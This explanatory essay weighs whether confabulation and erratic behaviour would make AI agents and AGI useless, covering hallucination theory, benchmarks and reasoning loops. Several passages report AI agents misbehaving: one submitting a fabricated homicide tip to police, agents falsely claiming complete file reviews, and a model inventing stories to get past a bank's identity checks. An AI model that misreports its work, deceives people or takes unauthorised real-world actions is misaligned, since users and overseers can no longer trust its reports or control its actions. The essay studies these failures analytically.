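# Whether unreliable, confabulating AI agents would make artificial general intelligence useless, and whether the behaviour can be fixed

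## The argument that unreliable AI would be useless

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and they sometimes report things that never happened. In July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model used a public web form to tell the Philadelphia police it had seen someone matching a suspect's description near the scene of an unsolved homicide. It had seen nobody, and the web page it was working from included no description of a suspect, according to PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*.

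Little harm came of it, because a spam filter stopped the message before any detective read it. Anthropic had told the model to invent sample tasks on random web pages and then carry them out, and the company says the tip was practice content that was not intended to mislead. But *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), which relays BBC reporting, dates the message to 18 July and the company's discovery of it to 28 September, more than two months later.

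A language model is a neural network trained to continue text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, so that it can act over many steps. Its output at each step becomes part of its input at the next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. By most accounts, no such system exists yet.

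A confabulation is a false statement produced fluently and with no sign of doubt. Most writers call it a "hallucination". Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system behaves, and how limited the harm is when it fails. It differs from how often the system succeeds on average. An agent that gets nine reports in ten right is still hard to rely on if nobody can tell which one is wrong.

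The police tip was unusual, but agents routinely misreport their own work, at least on some tasks. In a test described in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review sets of files, then compared each final report with a log of the files the agent had opened. According to their paper, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the agent did not read every file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report misled the user, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the unread files. A little over half of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. All five scenarios were file reviews, where skipping is easy and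 tempting, so the percentages probably don't apply to agents' work in general.

### The four premises

From faults like these one can build an argument that cleverer AI would not be worth having. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Confabulation and erratic behaviour will persist as agents become more general.
2. Errors accumulate, so long tasks fail.
3. Finding the errors costs about as much as doing the work.
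4. Work that people can neither trust nor cheaply check has no use.

Therefore a general AI of this kind would be useless, however clever it was.

The first premise is a forecast, without which the argument would describe only a temporary defect of current products. Under the second, a small error rate becomes a large one over a long task. This matters because the work people most want to give an AGI is long, such as a software project, an investigation or a year of a company's accounts. The third rules out the obvious solution of letting the system make mistakes and keeping only the good results. The fourth is less obvious than it looks, because it moves from what people can know about the work to what the work is worth. Someone who only wants a list of ideas to react to may not accept it.

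All four premises must also hold for the same tasks. If checking the AI's output takes little effort in some line of work, premise 3 fails there, and the argument doesn't apply to that work even if premises 1 and 2 are true of it. The premises must hold for nearly all tasks to support the unqualified conclusion that unreliable AI would be useless.

### Who asserts what

This version of the argument combines parts published by several critics. Those who come closest to stating its premises reject its conclusion, sometimes in the same essay.

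Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, supplies the first two premises. In early 2025, Marcus (2025) wrote in *AI agents hype versus reality redux* that "you can't build reliable agents unless you can solve the hallucination problem", and that nobody had a principled answer to it. That summer, Marcus (2025) added in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* that agents' tasks involve many steps, each with another chance of error, so errors eventually cause failures. He attributes both problems to mimicry, arguing that the models reproduce the kinds of words people use while doing a task, with no concept of what it means to delete a database or make up a calendar entry.

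Yet Marcus expects agents to be worth trillions eventually, and to be "among the biggest time-savers humanity has ever known". His premise 1 covers only systems built on language models alone. He thinks reliable agents will need what he calls neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules and symbols, and by 2026 he thought the industry had started to build it. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he gave that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, because its leaked source code contained a 3,167-line core of ordinary if-then logic. He still calls current AI an unpredictable, "jagged" mess. He infers that the rules make the difference from the structure of the code, without comparing the agent with and without them. But by counting conventional software wrapped around a model as progress, he concedes that premise 1 may not be true of the product,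 even if it is true of the model alone.

The best-known formula for Premise 2 comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) assumed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. He added on his slide: "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated this verdict in September 2025. The arithmetic is valid, but it rests on strong assumptions, which *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists: the error rate is constant, the errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one.

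LeCun does not think the models are useless either. In the same lecture he says they are good for drafting, polishing style and helping to write code. The lecture is partly out of date, because he also says the models are bad at using tools such as search engines, and tool use is now a defining feature of agents. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* records him calling the models "certainly useful" while denying that they lead to human-level intelligence. He does want human-level AI, and compares having such assistants to having a staff of smart people.

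In *Hallucination Stations*, Vishal Sikka of the software company VianAI Systems and Varin Sikka of Stanford argue from the theory of computation that some tasks need more computing steps than a language model performs, so the model will get them wrong or be right only by accident (Sikka and Sikka, 2025). That supports premise 1 for hard enough tasks. They apply the same limit to a model that checks another model's work, but this bears on only part of premise 3, which covers the cost of verification by any means, including by a person or an ordinary program. They also grant that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". They advise "extreme care" where accuracy matters, which is much milder advice than giving up on agents.

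The second half of the argument comes from a less technical source. In *The Deep Research problem*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans examined a table produced by Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He argued that it wouldn't help him if the next version got 91% of the table right instead of 85%, because if there are any mistakes in it, "I can't trust it." Only a model that was right every time would help, and he doubts that anyone knows whether such a model is possible. This is premise 4, and it relies on premise 3, since a reader who has to look up every figure again has saved no work. But Evans also stops short of concluding that unreliable AI is useless. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison excerpts on his blog, he likens the complaint to asking whether an Apple II, an early home computer, could match the uptime of a mainframe. It couldn't,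 but people found other uses for it.

### Three meanings of "useless"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "useless". Someone who says that an unreliable AGI would be useless may mean that a sensible person would not run it even for free. They may mean that it would have no value without supervision, so it could help a competent person who watches over it but could not take over that person's job. Or they may only mean that it would be worth less than its makers promised.

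No critic quoted above defends the claim that unreliable AI would have no value at all, and LeCun's list of good uses contradicts it. That claim would require premise 3 to hold for every task, including writing the first draft of an email that the sender will read through anyway.

The most serious claim is the one about supervision. In a post on X, Marcus shared the conclusion of a *New York Times* test of AI agents in office work, which was that AI can do well at complex tasks and still be unreliable in charge of an entire job. If that remains true of far more capable systems, the loss would be large, because much of the economic hope for AGI depends on it working without human supervision. Supervised systems would still have a lot of value. How much depends on the cost of supervision, which can't be settled by theory about language models because it depends on wages, error rates and the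 cost of mistakes.

The "less than promised" claim requires only premises 1 and 2, and whether it is true depends on what was promised. Marcus quotes two promises from the start of 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI that year to do what a PhD student or an early-career professional can do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought that the first agents might "join the workforce". By late summer, Marcus reported that mistakes had "greatly limited the utility" of the agents on sale. That could be true and the agents could still be worth paying for.

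### Can an AGI be unreliable at all?

The conclusion is about "a general AI of this kind", which could not exist under some definitions. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an overview for IBM that they updated in July 2026, find no consensus on what AGI means. Two of the definitions they collect differ on whether an AI of this kind could count as general.

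OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Marcus defines it as a flexible, general intelligence "with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

Marcus's definition of AGI requires reliability, so a system that keeps confabulating would not count as AGI. The argument then becomes one about whether AGI will arrive, and Marcus uses it that way. In his post about the *Times* test, he says that we will stop reading such reports when AGI comes. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he lists the unreliability of agents next to a forecast of no AGI in 2026 or 2027.

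OpenAI's definition doesn't mention reliability, but a system would need some to "outperform" people. A bookkeeping agent that invented one entry a month would not outperform a competent bookkeeper, however fast it worked. But an agent that proposed a hundred chemical compounds, of which three worked, might well outperform a chemist. So a system could qualify as AGI under the charter and still be erratic in work where a failed attempt does little harm. Bergmann and Downie report a similar view from researchers at Google DeepMind, who hold that AGI requires a certain level of performance as well as generality, and that a model that writes unreliable code has not reached that level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, by contrast, consider generality essential and conclude that advanced language models are already AGI. If they are right, unreliable AGI exists and people pay for it, so its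 usefulness can be measured.

The definitions also set different standards. Marcus asks for reliability comparable to a person's, and people misremember, skip pages and sign off on things they haven't read. Evans, with his table, asks for no mistakes at all. A system could meet Marcus's standard without ever coming close to Evans's, so Evans could still be right to call AI too unreliable long after Marcus's objection had stopped being true.

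The question of usefulness remains, whatever the system is called. How useful would an AI be if it had the range of skilled people and at its best matched their best work, but went wrong more often than they do or in ways that are harder to foresee?

### Confabulation and its neighbours

Critics tend to group several kinds of failure under "hallucination". These failures have different causes, and some are much easier for users to notice than others.

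The file reviews of Smyth and colleagues show clearly how confabulation differs from ordinary error. An agent that reads a file and overlooks a defect has made an ordinary error, as any reviewer might, but one that reports on a file it never opened has confabulated, because it had no reading to misreport.

Lying differs from both because the speaker could have told the truth but said something false to serve an end. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes a simulation by the testing company Vals AI in which six agents tried to get a refund for a passenger who had missed the deadline to claim. When the bank asked for identity checks that the absent customer could not complete, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made up reasons for her absence, first that she was overseas and later that she was somewhere remote with poor phone reception. It changed its story to fit the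 obstacle, which looks a lot like lying. However, Vals AI ran each model only once, and Gemini had at some point recognised that it was in a test.

In the same simulation, Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, consistently pursued a wrong goal. It sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to one member of parliament's office. It was following an instruction to try everything, not acting out of confusion, but it continued well past the point where the passenger could have wanted it to. Given the same instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight messages in twelve simulated weeks.

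Degenerate output is output that no longer serves any task, such as loops, gibberish or a fixation on something irrelevant. Claude Code had a mild case in the spring of 2026. Willison (2026), citing Anthropic's account, reports that a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn of a session, and the agent seemed "forgetful and repetitive". The bug was in the software around the model, so an agent can derail without a fault in the model itself.

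Some real cases are hard to classify. The tip to the Philadelphia police was fluent, false and showed no doubt, so it counts as confabulation. But the model had been told to make up sample tasks, and a person typing dummy text into a form would not be confabulating. The agent also pressed "submit" on a real police form, which was not on its list of forbidden actions, and that was at least as much of the problem as the false text.

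Premise 3 depends on how easily a user can notice a failure. Anyone can spot a loop, and 50 emails to one office will draw a complaint. A report on a file the agent never read, however, looks the same as a report on one it did read, so the user must open the log or the file to tell which it is. The argument about checking therefore rests mostly on confabulation.

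## Confabulation: its causes and whether it is unavoidable

Premise 1 is the forecast that confabulation will persist as agents become more general. Some people base this forecast on the fact that every generation of language models so far has confabulated. Others claim to have a proof that no language model can ever stop confabulating. A proof would be far stronger evidence, because no later model could overturn it. But each published proof rests on assumptions, and judging them requires knowing how confident falsehoods arise.

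Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain confabulation in detail in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They begin by asking DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. A model that had learned a wrong date from a web page would probably have repeated it, so three different dates look like guesses.

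### Why text prediction produces falsehoods

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which produces a "base model". Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would generate falsehoods even if every statement in its training text were true. Real training text also contains many mistakes, which are an obvious possible cause of confabulation.

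Their proof connects generating statements to judging whether they are valid. The judging task is to sort a mix of statements, half of them true and taken from real text, the other half plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can be used for this task, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. The model classifies a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise.

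If the model accepts a falsehood, it has a probability above 1/|E| of writing it, so a model that accepts many falsehoods will also write many.

It may also reject a true statement. Suppose the true statements it rejects make up 20% of real text. A well-trained base model gives about the same total probability, 20%, to everything below the threshold. But each true statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|. When false statements far outnumber true ones, |V|/|E| is close to zero, so the model must give nearly all of that 20% to false statements.

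Adding up the mistakes gives the bound:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 arises because true and false statements each make up half of the quiz. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. For the model, δ is the gap between the total probability it gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining. If the model gave those statements too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down would improve its predictions, and such a simple correction would already have been made during training.

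A calibrated model that misjudges 5% of the quiz will therefore write falsehoods at least about 10% of the time, provided that wrong statements vastly outnumber right ones. This argument does not depend on token-by-token generation, which LeCun blames for the problem. A redesigned model would face the same bound if its training still consisted of matching the distribution of text.

### Facts that appear only once

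A model can judge an unfamiliar spelling because spelling follows patterns, but reading a million birthdays doesn't help it guess the next person's, because birthdays follow no pattern. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound from the facts that appear only once in the training text.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Einstein's appears thousands of times, but 20 million of the statements are the only mention of a particular person's birthday, perhaps because the only source is an obituary. How often will the next birthday statement be about someone whose birthday was not in the text?

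Suppose that, in a collection of 100 million statements of people's birthdays, 20% are the only mention of that person's birthday. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, a new statement will be about someone missing from the collection about 20% of the time. If one statement is picked at random and set aside, the rest leave that person out only if the birthday appeared just once, which has a 20% chance. A new statement is in much the same position as the one set aside.

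If users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, the base model has no information for a fifth of their questions. It could answer "I don't know", but it has learned to imitate text, and people seldom write that they don't know a birthday. So it produces a date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365. These errors involve people who are missing from the training text. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how often such people come up.

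The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. Here *s* is the share of statements that appear once and *N* is the number of statements:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With *s* = 0.20 and *N* = 100 million, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so a calibrated base model gets at least 18% of the birthdays wrong. With one million statements, this lower bound drops below 8%. With ten thousand, the two subtracted terms add up to more than *s*, so the bound gives no information. The bound is therefore useful only for large bodies of facts. For those it is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above *s*.

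They expect real error rates to be higher than the bound, since real training text contains mistakes and real users ask questions unlike those in the text. Some errors also occur because a model is poorly suited to the question, not because it lacks facts. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1, the correct answer.

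### Why further training leaves the habit in place

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know". It reduces confabulation, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it has made models repeat fewer common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They argue that some confabulation remains because developers tune models to do well on tests, and most tests reward guessing.

Suppose a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and for the other 400 it has a best guess that is right one time in five. It scores 600 if it abstains on the 400 and about 680 if it guesses, but guessing also produces about 320 false statements. Under right-or-wrong marking, guessing scores higher on average because a guess has some chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench,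 might give some, but its marking guide could still rank "I don't know" below a decent answer containing invented facts.

This part of their account is less secure than the bounds. They show that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's confabulation it causes. Measuring that would require training the same model under both kinds of marking. Some supporting evidence comes from a chart that OpenAI published for GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). So post-training can damage a signal of uncertainty that pretraining had provided. If Kalai and colleagues are right, confabulation persists partly because of how models are scored, which developers could change.

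### Three impossibility results

People usually cite three papers to support the claim that confabulation is unavoidable, but the papers make such different assumptions that they are hardly about the same thing.

The bound for birthdays grew out of Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their standard example is a sentence about a named person who had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. Such sentences are common, so a good text predictor must give them a fair amount of probability, but almost any one that a model makes up will be false. If half of these sentences appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model will confabulate in about half of those it writes.

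The proof assumes that all training text is true, that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, that nobody prompts the model, and that the facts it has not seen are, on average, equally likely to be true. It shows that a model cannot both match the distribution of text and avoid ever inventing arbitrary facts. It gives no reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent books and articles, since most publications are mentioned in many places. Despite the "must" in their title, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding from the result that hallucination is inevitable. They expected post-training to reduce it but make the model less calibrated.

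The framework also defines truth oddly. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same framework, explains that a "fact" is anything the source of the training documents might contain. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. By that standard a correct new discovery is a hallucination, which makes the framework a poor guide to the research that people hope an AGI would do.

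Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much more general claim using a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They treat a language model as a computable function, a program that takes in a string and always returns one. They list all the models in some class, in every state of training, and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on down the list. Every listed model is therefore wrong on at least one question. If each correct answer is instead defined to differ from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

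This rules out a training procedure that yields a perfect question-answerer for every truth a program could compute. But Xu and colleagues constructed the truth in their proof to contradict the models, whereas real facts such as birthdays and court judgments weren't chosen that way. They extend the proof to real models by arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. This shows that any given model will get some questions wrong, but not that anyone has a reason to ask those questions. The argument also applies to every computer program that always returns an answer, not just to language models. And it counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a failure on an intractable logic problem, so it covers much more than confabulation.

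*Hallucination Stations* derives its limit by counting operations. To produce a token from an input of *N* tokens, a model performs roughly *N*² × *d* operations, whatever the question, where *d* is the size of its internal representation of each token. Sikka and Sikka measured a small Llama model on inputs of 17 tokens and found that it always used about 109 billion operations, whether it was asked to describe renewable energy or solve a small equation. Their examples of tasks that need more operations than a model performs include confirming that a proposed route through 20 cities is the shortest, which by brute force means comparing it with roughly 10¹⁷ others.

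The limit is real for a model that must answer at once, with no working, but some of their examples don't reach it. One is multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, which takes about *n*³ steps. A prompt that writes out both matrices has at least 2*n*² tokens, and the square of that is already more than *n*³, so the model has enough operations for the task, whether or not it uses them well. The harder examples, such as finding the shortest route, are hard for everyone. Kalai and colleagues remark that no program on a classical computer, however intelligent, can escape the laws of computational complexity. A logistics company can still deliver parcels without proving that its routes are optimal.

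### What the proofs leave open

Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never confabulates because it answers only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would not count as AGI, but it shows that confabulation is avoidable in principle. A model that often says "I don't know" no longer matches its training text, so the miscalibration term in the Kalai–Vempala bound grows until the bound no longer implies any hallucination. Xu and colleagues grant that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. A model asked for the provably shortest route can also reply that it hasn't checked every route.

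Abstaining reduces the range of questions a model answers. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Accepting fewer answers in return for fewer errors weakens the argument that unreliable AI is useless, because a user can see an "I don't know" at once and look elsewhere, whereas a false date passes unnoticed. This only works if the model abstains on the right questions. Other research they cite suggests that it could, since a model's internal activity, or disagreement between its repeated answers (as with the three birthdays), helped to predict whether it was right.

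Tools and long reasoning weaken two of the proofs in a different way, by changing the system. Xu and colleagues concede that their theorem for individual models doesn't apply to one that consults outside knowledge or tools, because it no longer learns the truth from training examples alone. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models overcome the limit they describe, because the computation in each step is still bounded and the number of reasoning tokens allowed is too small for many complex tasks. They present this as an intuition and leave the analysis for later. The bound on each step matters little when a task splits into small steps, as counting letters does. Their point about tokens holds for problems where the computation needed grows exponentially, since even a longer chain of reasoning soon becomes insufficient. An agent that can write and run an ordinary program can do much more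 computation than one that only reasons, since the program's operations don't count toward the model's limit.

Kalai and colleagues warn against expecting too much from search, though. Training on tests that mark answers as simply right or wrong still rewards a model for guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive. Their explanation of why confabulation persists therefore applies to agents with tools, even where the impossibility proofs do not.

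One can also accept that some error will always remain and ask how much, as Suzuki, He and colleagues do in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). Xu and colleagues prove that each model fails on infinitely many questions, but they don't give a failure rate. A model that failed only on questions whose number in the list is a perfect square would fail on infinitely many, yet it would get only 1,000 of the first million wrong, or 0.1%. Sikka and Sikka give no rate either, since they don't estimate how often people set tasks beyond the limit. This objection fails against Kalai and Vempala, whose result is a rate that could be large, so the answer to their result has to be abstention.

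None of the three results proves premise 1 for the systems people use as agents, which have had post-training, can search and run code, and can say that they don't know. The premise could still be true, but the case for it has to rest on the systems' track record and on whether developers choose to train models to abstain.

### How often current models confabulate

Two tests show how wide the range is. The first, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It measures what a model can recall without tools, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The questions have short, exact answers that only an expert would be likely to know, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than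 being wrong. A second model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Two scores from this test are easy to confuse. The index is the percentage of all questions that the model got right minus the percentage it got wrong. It runs from −100 to +100, and abstaining counts as zero. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right. It is the share of those that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer, so it differs from the share of the model's answers that are false.

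At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' revised edition of the test, with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The table lists two of these models alongside models from the original edition. Values marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Edition | Right | Wrong | Index | Hallucination rate |
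|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | v1 | 39% | ≈49% | ≈−10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1 | 36% | ≈31% | 4.8 | ≈49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | v1 | 16% | ≈22% | ≈−6 | 26% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | ≈59% | ≈5% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | ≈22% | 46 | ≈69% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low hallucination rate for its time because it abstained on most of the questions it couldn't answer, but there were so many of those that it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. Fable 5.1 got more questions right than any other model on the revised test. When it didn't know the answer, though, it usually gave a wrong one, and about a quarter of its answers were false, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's. Somebody who has to check every answer might prefer Fable because it leaves fewer questions unanswered, but somebody who can't check would be much better off with Carbon.

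Journalists also confuse the two scores. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, citing its top score on the index. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4% against Carbon's 11%. Argon is the closest model on the list to the database that returns "I don't know". It was not among the top three on the index, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

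The highest score on the index has risen quickly. When the test appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By the following spring, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 33. Carbon scored 54 on a harder set of questions, after Artificial Analysis had removed those that had become too easy for models. Most models score lower on the new set, so the improvement is probably larger than the rise from 4.8 to 54.

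It was not automatic, however. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* gives GPT-5.5 an index of only 20 that same spring, although it had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, in Artificial Analysis's published figures. Together these figures imply a hallucination rate of about 86%, slightly worse than that of GPT-5. A model can gain knowledge without becoming more willing to abstain, as GPT-5.5 did. This fits the view that training incentives cause much of the problem. Those incentives may be shifting, as Artificial Analysis now includes the test in its overall ranking of models. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%.

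AA-Omniscience is deliberately hard and forbids looking things up, so its rates don't describe ordinary use. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use by testing models in conversation. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions based on the tested model's answers. Each conversation has three turns, including two follow-ups, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. The instructions require the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims at every turn.

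An automated judge then splits the answers into single claims, fetches the cited sources in full, and checks whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, even if it is true, and the score is the share of checkable claims that fail. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge checks the whole answer for packages or functions that don't exist.

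Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 30.2% of its claims failing when it could search the web and 60.0% when it could not. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the figures were 38.2% and 53.8%. Search helped a lot, but models still often misreported the contents of sources they had found. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model correctly cited the paper behind a factual quiz called SimpleQA but said that the quiz covers "time-sensitive knowledge", an error that a reader who only checked that the paper exists would have missed. The quiz's designers required answers that don't change over time.

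Fan and colleagues also found that confabulation increased in later turns, as models built on their own earlier mistakes. Letting a model reason before answering reduced confabulation, but more reasoning didn't always reduce it further. Models often declined to answer questions about entirely made-up things, but filled in details about real, obscure ones. The theory of rare facts predicts errors on obscure topics, and the test targets them by drawing half of its research questions from papers with between 5 and 30 citations.

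The makers of the tested models have since replaced them several times, so the results probably make the agents of late 2026 look worse than they are. The results are also somewhat rough. The automated judge agreed with human checkers on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, in a sample of about 120 claims from one subject. The two human checkers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

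The same kind of model seems to confabulate rarely on easier questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the reference answers are wrong, and that models of the GPT-5 family make unsupported claims only about 1% of the time when writing at length on well-documented topics. Similar systems can therefore give a user a rate of 1% or 30%, depending on how obscure the subject is, and the user can't tell which from the prose. Checking is slow where the rate is high. The two human checkers, both postgraduate students, needed about ten hours for their 120 or so claims because they had to understand the papers first.

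## Erratic and degenerate behaviour in long-running agents

Confabulation can happen in a single answer, but agents also fail in ways that take time to develop, such as repeating themselves, losing track of the task after a small misunderstanding, or reporting work they haven't done. Premise 1 covers these failures too. Whether they will persist depends on their causes, and researchers understand the simplest of these failures much better than the most complex.

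### Repetition

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and a separate procedure, called decoding, picks one. The obvious procedure, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token. Holtzman and colleagues showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) that decoding methods that look for the most likely text produce bland, repetitive writing, and sometimes an endless loop.

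Each time a model repeats a sentence, it gives a higher probability to repeating it again, because text that has already repeated a sentence twice, such as a song lyric, quite often does so again. Once another repetition is the most likely continuation, greedy decoding will repeat the sentence indefinitely.

Picking tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, breaks the loop but can derail the text, because the thousands of unsuitable tokens come up often in total even though each is very unlikely. In one example from Holtzman and colleagues, a model that sampled this way invented the word "umidauda", apparently a kind of bird. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, enough for their probabilities to add up to, say, 95%, and picks at random from those. The less confident the model is, the more tokens this method keeps, from perhaps two to hundreds.

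Truncated sampling reduced loops but didn't remove their cause. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) blamed the training objective, which leaves models giving too much probability to repeats. Training models to make repeats less likely made their text less repetitive, even with greedy decoding.

Loops became rarer as models grew and their training data improved, but returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from a mathematics contest for American high schools. They counted a response as a loop if it contained the same passage of about 30 words at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and a related model with 32 billion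 looped in 37%. Another small model, trained to imitate the output of a larger "teacher", looped in 30% of responses, compared with the teacher's 4%. Pipis and colleagues suspect that the extra looping comes from imperfect learning, since a perfect imitator would have looped as rarely as its teacher.

A student trained to imitate a teacher could get stuck repeating an action that the teacher takes only occasionally. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the student can't tell the correct step from nine others, it spreads the 70% evenly over all ten, giving each 7%. Restating the fact keeps its 30% and becomes the most likely action, so greedy decoding picks it. This doesn't advance the proof, so the student faces the same choice and restates the fact again.

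A model can also loop while doing new work. On one contest problem, a model repeatedly misapplied a divisibility rule in the same way, reached a contradiction and started again. Pipis and colleagues found that adding randomness removed most loops, but they call it a stopgap because the small models still took much longer than their teacher models to reach an answer.

The best commercial models of 2025 also looped, but rarely. For *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues wrote 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, looped on 5% to 7% of these problems, while the worst open model looped on 62%. The two commercial models never looped on problems from two difficult but ordinary tests. Pipis and colleagues found a link between looping and model size, but Duan and colleagues found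 no clear link, so it isn't safe to assume that larger models will solve the problem.

Software can catch loops. Duan and colleagues used the internal activity of two open models to tell looping from normal reasoning with about 99% accuracy. Before the text repeated word for word, the reasoning often began to revisit the same points, with a burst of sentences starting "But" or "Wait". Even without access to a model's internals, an ordinary program can count repeated phrases and stop the run.

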